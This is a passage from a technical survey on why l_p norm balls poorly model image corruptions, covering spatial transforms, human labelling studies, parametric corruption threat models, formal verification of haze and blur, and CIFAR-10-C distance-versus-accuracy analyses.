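A norm compares the values at the same position in two pictures, so moving the content can produce a huge distance. If a picture consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture, the l_2 distance between the original and the shifted version is √3072, about 55.4, which is the largest possible at that size.

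Real photographs give less extreme distances, but they are still large. Sharif and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, with slightly rotated or shifted copies. In each copy, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The changes had l_2 norms of at least 15.83 and l_infinity norms of at least 0.87, roughly 32 and 28 times the standard radii. People can still recognize the dog and the horse, but the networks under attack classified them as "cat" and "truck".

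These two pictures come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which tested how well classifiers withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. Anyone would notice a rotation of 30 degrees, but it rarely makes an object hard to name. The worst-case test tried 775 combinations on each picture (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted the picture as a failure if any of them caused an error.

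| Network | Unaltered | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l_infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training within the norm ball gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST the adversarially trained network did much worse than the ordinary one. Rotation pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame, which might have explained the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added a black margin so that no content was lost, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still reached only 6.6% accuracy in the worst case. These networks are all old, and newer ones may cope better with rotation, but the norm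 of a rotation does not depend on the network.

Shifts also give the clearest counterexample for l_infinity. If a photograph has a pure black pixel immediately to the left of a pure white one, shifting the photograph one pixel to the right puts the black value where the white one was. The l_infinity distance between the two images is then 1, the largest possible. A ball that includes the shifted image must therefore have a radius of 1, which means it also contains every image of every class. Goodfellow's preference for l_infinity does not extend to shifts, because moving a digit slightly can change some pixels as much as replacing it with another digit does.

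*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) replaces the l_p distance with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far. A short shift therefore counts as a small change.

### How people label pictures at a fixed norm

Rotations and shifts show that a small norm is not necessary. To show that it is not sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in total. Each participant saw one of three sets of pictures and chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One set was unaltered, another was altered only to fool a network, and the last contained versions of the same pictures altered to mislead people as well, at the same or nearly the same norm. The networks were adversarially trained models from Mądry and colleagues.

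A member of the team edited the misleading MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10, the team used gradient attacks guided by SSIM, a measure of how structurally similar two pictures are. They aimed for high similarity when people were meant to recognise the picture and low similarity when they were not.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
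|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The MNIST result is the most convincing. People gave the original label to only 3% of the edited digits, and their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, so most of these images had become other digits. On the misleading CIFAR-10 images, confidence was only about 3. Many of those images had probably become hard to recognize without turning into anything else.

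The CIFAR-10 radii were also larger than usual. The l_2 radius of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench radius, and the l_infinity radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds, but add that attacks on networks might then fail too. So their CIFAR-10 data do not show that a ball of standard radius contains label-changing perturbations.

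Perturbations that mislead people count against enlarging the ball until it covers ordinary changes. A ball that includes the rotated dog or horse needs an l_2 radius of at least 15.83, so it also includes all the perturbations of norm 6 that lowered people's accuracy to 57%. The rotated pictures are not the ones that misled people, so this comparison rules out only a single radius for the whole dataset.

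### What if the correct label is disputed?

The argument needs an agreed label only for the claim that a preserves the label and b changes it; the rest is a comparison of numbers. Muthukumar and colleagues use an ideal function h* that gives every picture exactly one correct label. They treat benchmark corruptions of every severity as label-preserving, although they remark that severe weather and digital corruptions tend to remove most of the signal.

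One clear pair is enough, so a critic can give up these doubtful cases. Tramèr and colleagues allow a picture to be "un-labelable", and do not count a change to that state as a change of class. When they test altered digits on people, they count the label as changed only if about 70% agree on a new one. By these standards, the hidden bird does not count as a label-changing perturbation, and many of the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures may not either. The goldfinch that became a pineapple still counts, and nobody doubts the label of a photograph shifted by one pixel, so those two remain a clear pair.

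Borji would have human experts or physical measurements, rather than the average person, determine the correct label. That may change the labels of borderline pictures, but it seems unlikely to change the labels of these clear ones. Because the label depends on the task, each task has its own pairs, and a radius chosen for one task may be wrong for another.

A norm can even be tested without correct labels, by measuring what share of people still give an altered picture its original label. If the norm measured the threat, perturbations of equal norm would leave this share about equal. In the studies by Sharif and colleagues, the shares were 89% and 57% at the same l_2 norm, and 79% and 36% at the same l_infinity norm. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, also avoided labels by asking people to pick the altered pictures that looked closest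 to an original. People largely agreed about closeness, and their choices could differ from a ranking by l_1 norm. Disagreement about labels therefore makes it harder to say for how many corruptions a norm is a poor measure, but the objection to the norm still holds.

### The same objection to other distances

The argument also applies to distances other than l_p norms. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without any misaligned pairs is as hard as solving the classification task. Suppose someone had such a distance for ImageNet. They could store one labelled picture for each of the 1,000 classes and give every new picture the label of the nearest stored one. This would never make a mistake, because every picture would be closer to the example of its own class than to the example of any other class.

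SSIM is meant to match people's judgements of image quality better than a norm does, but its scores also fail to match perceived similarity for some pairs of images. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 (1 means identical) between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. The slightly transformed picture of a horse scored 0.36 against its original.

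No radius can be right for any distance that anyone is likely to build, so this flaw alone is no reason to prefer another distance to an l_p norm. It is more useful to compare how often each distance gives the wrong result for changes that matter in practice. The l_p norms do badly on this measure, because a mild blur, a patch on the sky or a one-pixel shift is enough to produce a misaligned pair.

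Another option is to combine several measures. Engstrom and colleagues see allowing rotations and shifts alongside small pixel changes as the next step towards a better notion of similarity. Sharif and colleagues call the idea promising but warn that it matters how the measures are combined. Requiring a change to pass every test still excludes the harmless rotations that fail the norm test, while accepting a change that passes any one test still admits every label-changing perturbation that passes the loosest test. A small norm ball together with a modest range of rotations can avoid both problems for those two kinds of change, provided that each limit is low enough to preserve the label.

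## The case for describing each corruption by its own parameters

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations in degrees and shifts in pixels, regardless of the norm of the resulting change. One can similarly limit a blur by the width of its kernel, JPEG compression by its quality setting, and an obstruction by its size and position. On this view, a threat model should describe the process that damages an image. That process often has only a few parameters, and an engineer may know which values will occur in practice.

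### From a norm to a range of settings

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, gave this idea a general form. Let T(x; c) be the picture that results when a transformation with parameters c acts on x, and let C be the set of permitted parameters. A classifier h is safe at x if

$$h(T(x;c))=h(x)\quad\text{for every } c\in C.$$

The norm ball is the special case T(x; c) = x + c with ‖c‖ ≤ ε. Its parameter c is the perturbation itself, which has 150,528 entries for an ImageNet picture. Gaussian blur has one parameter, its standard deviation, and motion blur has two, length and angle.

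A corruption described by so few parameters often has a correct limit. Stronger Gaussian blur removes more detail, so for a given picture and task there is usually a blur width up to which the label stays correct and beyond which nobody could name the object. The proof that no radius can be right requires a label-preserving change at least as large as a label-changing one, and such a pair seldom exists when only the blur width varies.

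The right limit still differs between pictures and tasks. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, left motion blur out of a test of question-answering models because it may change what a picture means. For example, motion blur can make a parked car look like it is moving.

Because image files store pixel values as whole numbers, many corruption settings produce identical pictures. Pei and colleagues used this to check every possible result. Averaging over square windows from 2 to 10 pixels wide gives nine pictures. A fixed mask of 41 × 41 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 picture in 184 × 184 = 33,856 positions. By contrast, an l_infinity ball of radius 4/255 allows nine levels for every pixel value that isn't close to black or white, so it contains up to 9^150,528 pictures, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

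### Blur as a curve in pixel space

As the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian blur grows from zero, the blurred picture moves along a curve through pixel space, starting at the original. Motion blur has two parameters, so it traces out a surface. A patch with a fixed pattern also traces out a surface as its position in the picture varies.

A ball around the original contains the whole curve only if its radius R reaches the furthest point. It then also contains every perturbation of that length in every other direction. Comparing volumes gives an idea of the excess. The curve itself has no volume, so surround it with a tube of radius ρ, which contains every picture within ρ of some blurred version. If the curve has length L and pictures have d values, the tube fills roughly this share of the ball:

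$$\frac{L}{R}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\pi}}\,\Big(\frac{\rho}{R}\Big)^{d-1}.$$

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 pixel values. We set ρ to 0.5, the standard l_2 radius, and R to 4.6, the l_2 norm of the change that a mild blur makes to a picture with one black-white edge from top to bottom. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the share is below 10^−2900 for any plausible L.

Most of the extra perturbations in the ball look like faint noise and do not change the label, so its volume does not measure harm. But attacks and adversarial training search for the most damaging point, and in the ball they can search 3,072 dimensions instead of one. The tube can itself serve as a threat model that permits any blur in the range followed by any small l_2 perturbation, without requiring the much larger ball.

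### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Once the parameters and their range are fixed, there are two ways to score a classifier. The average-case score draws the parameters from a probability distribution p, while the worst-case score counts a picture as correct only if the classifier is right for every permitted setting:

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\,\mathbf{1}[h(T(x;c))=y],\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[h(T(x;c))=y].$$

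The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Corruption accuracy is an average-case score that weights all severities equally. The worst-case score requires a range but no weights, and it cannot exceed the average.

Average and worst-case robustness can differ greatly. Pei and colleagues moved a mask over ten ImageNet pictures and found that VGG-19, an older network, changed its answer at an average of 1,657 of the 33,856 positions, or about 5%. A single such position is enough for a picture to fail the worst-case test. They also smoothed 100,000 pictures with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, at four window sizes. MobileNet, a network designed for phones, gave the same answer at all four sizes for only 28.5% of the pictures, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 70.7%.

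Average accuracy is useful for estimating how many of next month's photographs an app will label correctly. A worst-case score suits a system that must work with every lens within a manufacturer's tolerances, or one whose attacker can choose the corruption's setting. But it doesn't measure how many settings cause a failure, so a classifier that fails on a picture at one mask position scores the same for that picture as one that fails at half of them.

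### Proving robustness to haze

Checking settings one by one works for nine blur windows, but it leaves gaps when a parameter varies continuously and a program tests only some of its values. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, closed these gaps for haze, which they model by mixing the picture with a single haze colour C:

$$x'=(1-\epsilon)\,x+\epsilon\,C,\qquad 0\le\epsilon\le 1.$$

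Here ε is the density of the haze, not a norm. The perturbation is ε(C − x), so the hazy pictures lie on a straight line from x to a uniform picture of colour C. This linearity suits Marabou, a verifier that determines whether a set of linear and piecewise linear constraints has a solution. Paterson and colleagues gave it the network's equations, the haze equation, a maximum density p, and the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, no haze of density up to p can change the network's answer.

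Paterson and colleagues also wrote formulas for contrast and blur. The contrast formula replaces each pixel value x with (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and the blur formula uses a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is proportional to ε. Pixel values do not change linearly with ε in either case, and they tested both corruptions only at individual settings, without proofs.

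The haze experiment compared two small networks, 1A and 1B, that read speed-limit signs. For four of the signs, the table gives the smallest l_infinity perturbation and the thinnest haze that caused an error.

| Sign | l_infinity, 1A | l_infinity, 1B | Haze, 1A | Haze, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| No. 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| No. 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
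| No. 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On the first two signs, 1B withstands larger l_infinity perturbations but less haze than 1A. On sign 114, the networks tie in l_infinity, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The l_infinity values move in steps of about 0.004, so networks that tie may still differ slightly. These are also selected examples, but they show that the l_infinity result for a picture does not reliably indicate which network copes better with haze on it.

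One CIFAR-10 picture illustrates why proofs are useful. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a density that works and one that fails, suggested that a network classified a truck correctly up to a haze density of 0.365. Marabou found an error at 0.0723. The network classified the truck as a car there and at 0.15, correctly at 0.18, and incorrectly again at 0.365. Binary search is reliable only if a classifier that fails at one density also fails at all higher ones, so it can miss errors at lower densities. This network was only about 49% accurate on clean pictures, and larger networks are much harder to verify.

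### Blur in a wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to verify blur for an aircraft-mounted infrared system that detects wildfires. From far away, a new fire is smaller than one pixel, and the sensor's optics smear its energy over a 5 × 5 pixel patch. The pattern depends on where the fire falls within the central pixel (x and y), on a blur parameter σ that varies between manufactured units, and on the fire's intensity I.

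The manufacturer supplied a function that computes the patch from these values, but it contains operations that verifiers can't handle. Refaeli and colleagues therefore trained a small network B to imitate it. They placed B in front of the detector f, with a fixed layer E between them that inserts the patch into a recorded background picture. The combined network has only four inputs, and the property to prove is

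$$f\big(E(B(x,y,\sigma,I))\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{for all permitted } x,\,y,\,\sigma,\,I,$$

where τ is the score above which the system reports a fire. No pixel norm appears anywhere in this specification, and a standard verifier can work on it because the whole chain is an ordinary neural network.

They ran one query for each background, with a time limit of four hours.

| Result | Backgrounds | Share | Average time |
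|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the detector always reports the fire | 548 | 27% | 8,014 s |
| Counterexample | 212 | 11% | 43.5 s |
| No answer within four hours | 1,251 | 62% | – |

The paper's set-up mentions 1,698 blur queries, but the results add up to 2,011. Refaeli and colleagues also checked a property with only one parameter, that a brighter fire should never lower the detector's score. The verifier settled all 2,011 of these queries within five minutes each, proving 1,134 and finding counterexamples for 877. Blur's four parameters, though few compared with the number of pixels, were too many for the verifier to settle most blur queries, even on a network of only 92,481 weights.

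The proofs cover the imitation network B, not the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues report that the difference between the two was below the sensor's noise on validation data, so a wrong conclusion is unlikely but still possible. The blur also affects only the fire, not the background, so the task is narrower than verifying a classifier against blur of a whole photograph.

### Adversarial rectangles

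Occlusion is harder to reduce to a few numbers, because the covering object can look like anything. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) handles this with the rectangular occlusion attack. The attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fills it with any pattern:

$$\max_{i,j,\,v}\ L\big(\theta,\ (1-m_{ij})\odot x+m_{ij}\odot v,\ y\big),$$

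where m_ij is the mask with its corner at position (i, j) and v is the pattern. This combines two kinds of threat model. The position has two parameters, while the pattern comes from an l_infinity ball so large that it can contain every possible filling. The attack resembles an l_0 attack, but the changed pixels must be neighbours, as they are under a sticker.

The rectangle is a simplification, since real stickers and glasses have other shapes and an attacker can't always place them at will. The attack is also much harsher than mud or a leaf. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022), it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 32.9%. A classifier that withstood every pattern in every position would also withstand any natural obstruction that fits inside the rectangle, so the test is sound but strict for natural occlusion. The rectangle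 must be too small to hide the object or show a different one, so choosing its size again requires a judgement about labels.

### Learning the parameters from examples

Some changes have no convenient formula, for example a change in the light that falls on a room. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start instead from pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version of it. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce altered versions of a picture x from a short list of numbers z. The threat model is then

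$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\ \|z\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

where g is the trained generator. There is still a norm ball, but it limits the code z and not the pixels. The set S(x) also changes with the picture, because g takes x as an input.

Wong and Kolter require two properties of such a set, one for each way of scoring. For worst-case scoring, the set must contain a close approximation of each real altered picture. For average-case scoring, random codes must produce the real alterations with high probability. They prove that training the autoencoder well gives the set both properties, but only for alterations like those in the example pairs.

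In their main experiment, they trained the generator on 12 CIFAR-10 corruptions from the blur, weather and digital categories, all at the highest severity. They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on these corruptions, on three others absent from training, and on the worst code within radius 3.9, the median size of the codes for real corruptions.

| Training | Clean | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 |
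|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| On the corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

Training on corrupted pictures gives an average accuracy of 87.7% but a worst-case accuracy of 37.2%. Adversarial training on the learned set improves both and barely reduces clean accuracy. The worst-case comparison is biased toward this method, because the same generator produces both the training and the test perturbations. The result on three new corruptions is better evidence, although each belongs to a category seen in training.

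The method also works with real photographs. Wong and Kolter learned a set of lighting changes from a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting, and used it to train networks that label the materials in a picture. At the largest radius, these networks reached 35.4% worst-case accuracy, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training on the lit pictures.

### Vision-language models under blur and occlusion

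Parametric descriptions don't depend on the type of model, so researchers now apply them to vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such models with up to 10 billion parameters. For motion blur, they averaged pixels along a horizontal line 15 to 34 pixels long. For lens occlusion, they strongly blurred two to four randomly placed ellipses. They drew one random setting of each corruption for each picture.

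The table gives accuracy on 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests (DrivingVQA) and on 1,117 questions about objects around a car (NuScenes-QA-mini).

| Model | Theory: clean | Blur | Occlusion | Objects: clean | Blur | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 55.3% | 53.8% | 42.1% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 50.7% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 36.3% | 37.2% |
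| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 53.8% | 53.2% | 44.5% | 39.8% | 44.7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 44.4% | 44.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% | 43.6% |

Most changes are small, and with about a thousand questions a difference of one or two points may be chance. Alpamayo, a driving model built by Nvidia, has the clearest losses, on the questions about objects. The other models may still see poorly through blur, since their accuracy on clean images is low and a model can answer some theory questions from knowledge of traffic rules alone. The test had no condition without a picture, which would have shown how many questions the models can answer that way.

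The corruptions sometimes made uncertainty estimates worse by more than they reduced accuracy. Mammen and colleagues computed an uncertainty score for each answer and measured how often a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one, where 50% is chance. For Gemma on the theory questions, motion blur reduced this figure from 55.1% to 49.6%, so the score no longer helped to identify errors. All these figures are averages over random settings, and searching for the most harmful blur for each picture would probably reveal many more errors.

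### Can a list of corruptions ever be complete?

A parametric threat model covers only the corruptions that somebody thought of. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed for ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C that a classifier can also do well on a list of corruptions because its training resembled the list. Researchers who use data augmentation (training on altered pictures) usually leave out the exact corruptions in the test, but Mintun and colleagues found that this precaution is too weak. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks similar to motion blur, and training on it reduces errors under motion blur.

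One study measured how closely training alterations resemble a corruption by recording how each changes a network's internal features, averaged over many images. It then calculated the distance between the corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. Across 512 combinations of training alterations, error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

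They next built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C by this kind of measure. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The new set, called ImageNet-C̄, includes the checkerboard and sparkles corruptions that Muthukumar and colleagues later used for occlusion.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new set |
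|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, lost nearly all of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several differently altered copies of a picture, kept more than half. Five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different architecture, showed no consistent loss, so the new set isn't simply harder. The gains were especially poor for occlusion. The strongest method in the table had 49.8% error on the checkerboard, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training. Only AutoAugment helped much there, perhaps because its rotations and shifts leave empty areas in the training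 pictures.

Mintun and colleagues still see a use for lists of corruptions. Training on one alteration helps with others that resemble it, and adding unrelated alterations does little damage, so a broad mixture can protect against many corruptions at once. They recommend splitting corruption types, like any other data, into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. The extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the test corruptions to serve this purpose well.

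The parameters of different corruptions also lack a common unit. In *DISTRACT*, Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested models that track an object through a video under blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. They caution that corruptions with the same severity number do not necessarily look equally severe. An l_p norm puts all corruptions on one scale, but that scale is misleading.

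A norm ball covers only one kind of threat and leaves out most blurs, so the incompleteness of a list of corruptions is no reason to prefer a norm ball. How much the missing corruptions matter depends on the application. The maker of the wildfire detector knows the lens and its tolerances, so a range of blur parameters covers that source of error almost completely. A service that labels whatever pictures people upload has no such specification, and a good score on 15 corruptions is weak evidence of how it will perform on a sixteenth that looks different from all of them.

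## Does distance from the original track the harm of a corruption?

The common scale that an l_p norm provides would be informative if corruptions further from the original picture also did more harm. Harm can mean that the corruption makes the classifier answer wrongly, or that it degrades the picture so much that the original label is no longer correct. Much more data exists on the first kind of harm than on the second.

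### Distance and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

Kireev and colleagues measured the average l_2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 pictures and their corrupted versions for all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at all five severities. They also tested a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, after ordinary training, and it labelled 95.1% of clean pictures correctly. The table covers eight of the corruptions. Each distance is the average of the five published values, and each accuracy is also averaged over the five severities.

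| Corruption | l_2 at severity 1 | l_2 at severity 5 | Mean l_2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 1.63 | 83.8% |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 2.04 | 79.3% |
| Motion blur | 2.40 | 4.97 | 3.91 | 79.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 3.99 | 47.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 | 6.14 | 84.4% |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 6.84 | 88.5% |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 7.13 | 93.3% |
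| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 9.82 | 80.6% |

Motion blur and Gaussian noise move an image almost equally far from the original, but the network classifies 79.1% of the blurred images correctly and 47.1% of the noisy ones. Brightening moves an image nearly twice as far as either and lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points. JPEG compression moves it about half as far as motion blur does and lowers accuracy by almost 16 points. The distances do not depend on the network, but the accuracies come from a single network from 2021, and a newer one would probably do better.

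Distance tracks harm no better when the other seven corruptions are included. The 15 corruptions form 105 pairs, and if distance tracked harm, the corruption with the larger mean distance would have the lower accuracy in nearly every pair. It does in only about 40% of them, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Distance tracks severity much better. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, distance rises at each severity level while the same network's accuracy falls.

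| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean l_2 distance | 3.02 | 4.33 | 5.11 | 5.94 | 6.90 |
| Accuracy | 87.6% | 82.3% | 76.2% | 69.2% | 57.9% |

So the l_2 norm is a reasonable guide to how strongly corruptions affect the pictures in this benchmark when one averages over many kinds of corruption, but it fails as a way to compare one kind with another.

No l_2 limit separates the harmful noise from the nearly harmless brightening. Any limit that excludes the mildest Gaussian noise, at 2.19, also excludes the mildest brightening, at 2.26. The strongest brightening is at 12.95, and a limit that admits it admits all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, based on their average distances. The standard radius of 0.5 admits only one of the 75, defocus blur at severity 1.

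### Why equal distances do unequal damage

Kireev and colleagues report these mismatches without explaining them, but the first step of a convolutional network suggests a likely reason. Such a network begins by computing many weighted sums over small patches of the picture. If w holds the weights of one sum, a perturbation δ changes the result by

$$w\cdot\delta=\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta,$$

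where θ is the angle between the weights and the perturbation. The norm fixes only the factor ‖δ‖₂. Depending on the angle, the change can be anything from zero to the full product.

A sum with weights −1 and +1 on two neighbouring pixels responds to edges. Raising both pixels by 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 changes it by 0.2, although both perturbations have an l_2 norm of 0.14. Brightening is close to the first case. Noise often produces the second, so it creates small false edges all over the picture, while blur mostly weakens existing edges. This is only a sketch, because a real network stacks many layers on top of these sums, but it fits the order in which the three corruptions reduce accuracy.

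Harm also depends on the network's training data. Kireev and colleagues trained one network only on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, which corresponds to an l_2 norm of about 2.77 on CIFAR-10. When they tested it at noise levels from 0 to 0.1, the loss was lowest slightly below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on much fainter noise than on the noise used in training. In a similar test on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, they added noise to only half of the training pictures. Noise of standard deviation 0.2 then produced about 1.6 times the loss of noise at 0.45. For these networks, distance does not track harm even when only the strength of the Gaussian noise varies.

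### When severity rises and distance does not

For 11 of the 15 corruptions, the average l_2 distance grows at every step from severity 1 to severity 5. For motion blur, it dips slightly from 4.33 at severity 3 to 4.32 at severity 4. For frost, it peaks at severity 3, and for frosted-glass blur, it falls twice before rising sharply. Only elastic distortion has a distance that falls at every step: 7.37, 6.79, 6.11, 5.67, 4.76.

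Elastic distortion moves pixels instead of recolouring them. If the pixel at position i takes its new value from a point a short way off, at displacement u_i, then the change is roughly the displacement times the local slope of the picture:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2\approx\sum_i\big(u_i\cdot\nabla x_i\big)^2.$$

Each pixel contributes to the norm according to how far it moves and how sharply the picture changes there, regardless of whether its neighbours move in the same direction. Shifting the whole picture by two pixels therefore gives a large norm, although every shape stays intact, while a local warp of half a pixel bends the shapes but gives a small norm. The distances probably fall because the milder settings move the picture more as a whole and the harsher settings warp it more locally. On the same pictures, LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a network's internal features, dips slightly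 at first and then rises.

JPEG compression has a different problem. Its distance rises at every step, but only from 1.59 to 2.38, while the distance of Gaussian noise more than doubles. The reason lies in the rounding. For a wave pattern with coefficient a and a rounding step q, the error is

$$e=\big|a-q\cdot\mathrm{round}(a/q)\big|.$$

Suppose a is 10. With a step of 8, the decoder restores 8 and the error is 2. With a step of 16, it restores 16 and the error is 6. With a step of 24, the coefficient rounds to zero and the error is 10. Larger steps leave the error at 10 because the pattern is already gone. Converting patterns back into pixels preserves Euclidean length (apart from the colour conversion), so the l_2 distance levels off in the same way. Photographs contain many fine patterns with small coefficients, and losing one adds very little to the norm, even if a classifier relied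 on it. The CIFAR-10-C settings also stop at quality 40, which keeps the range of distances narrow.

### How far outside the l_infinity limit?

The l_2 measurements also give a minimum for the l_infinity norm. A perturbation that changes no value by more than ‖δ‖_∞ has an l_2 norm of at most √d times that amount, so

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt d},\qquad \sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4.$$

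The usual l_inf limit is 8/255. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) still uses it for an attack on AI agents that operate a computer. On CIFAR-10, no perturbation within this limit has an l_2 norm above 1.74. Of the 75 average l_2 distances in CIFAR-10-C, 69 exceed 1.74.

The l_infinity norm of motion blur at severity 1 must average at least 11/255. For JPEG compression, the minimum average is 7.3/255 at severity 1 and 9/255 at severity 2. A perturbation reaches these minimums only if it changes every value by the same amount. Blur and JPEG errors are largest near edges, so the true averages are higher, and even the mildest JPEG setting probably pushes most pictures outside the l_infinity ball. For the mildest defocus blur, the minimum is only 2/255, so a typical picture could fall inside or outside the ball.

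Gaussian noise allows a better estimate. An l_2 distance of 2.19 implies a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the largest of 3,072 random draws usually exceeds 3.5 standard deviations. The mildest noise in the benchmark therefore has an l_infinity norm of about 0.14 or more, over four times the limit.

### An error does not prove that the label is gone

Most of the pictures with Gaussian noise still contained enough information to be labelled correctly, although the first network's accuracy on them was only 47.1%. Kireev and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 with noise on half of its training pictures, and it labelled 90.8% of the same noisy test pictures correctly.

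Kireev and colleagues also compared seven training methods on other corruptions. The best accuracy on JPEG compression was 90.5%, up from 79.3% with ordinary training. On frosted-glass blur, the best was 80.4%, up from 56.6%. But on reduced contrast, no method beat the 76.4% of ordinary training.

Taking the best of the seven networks' accuracies for each corruption comes closer to measuring how much information survives. If we repeat the count with these accuracies, the more distant corruption has the lower accuracy in 57 of the 105 pairs, slightly more than the half expected by chance. The best accuracies still understate what a perfect classifier could do, and they favour noise because two of the seven networks were trained on it. But the mismatch between distance and harm does not come only from the weaknesses of one network.

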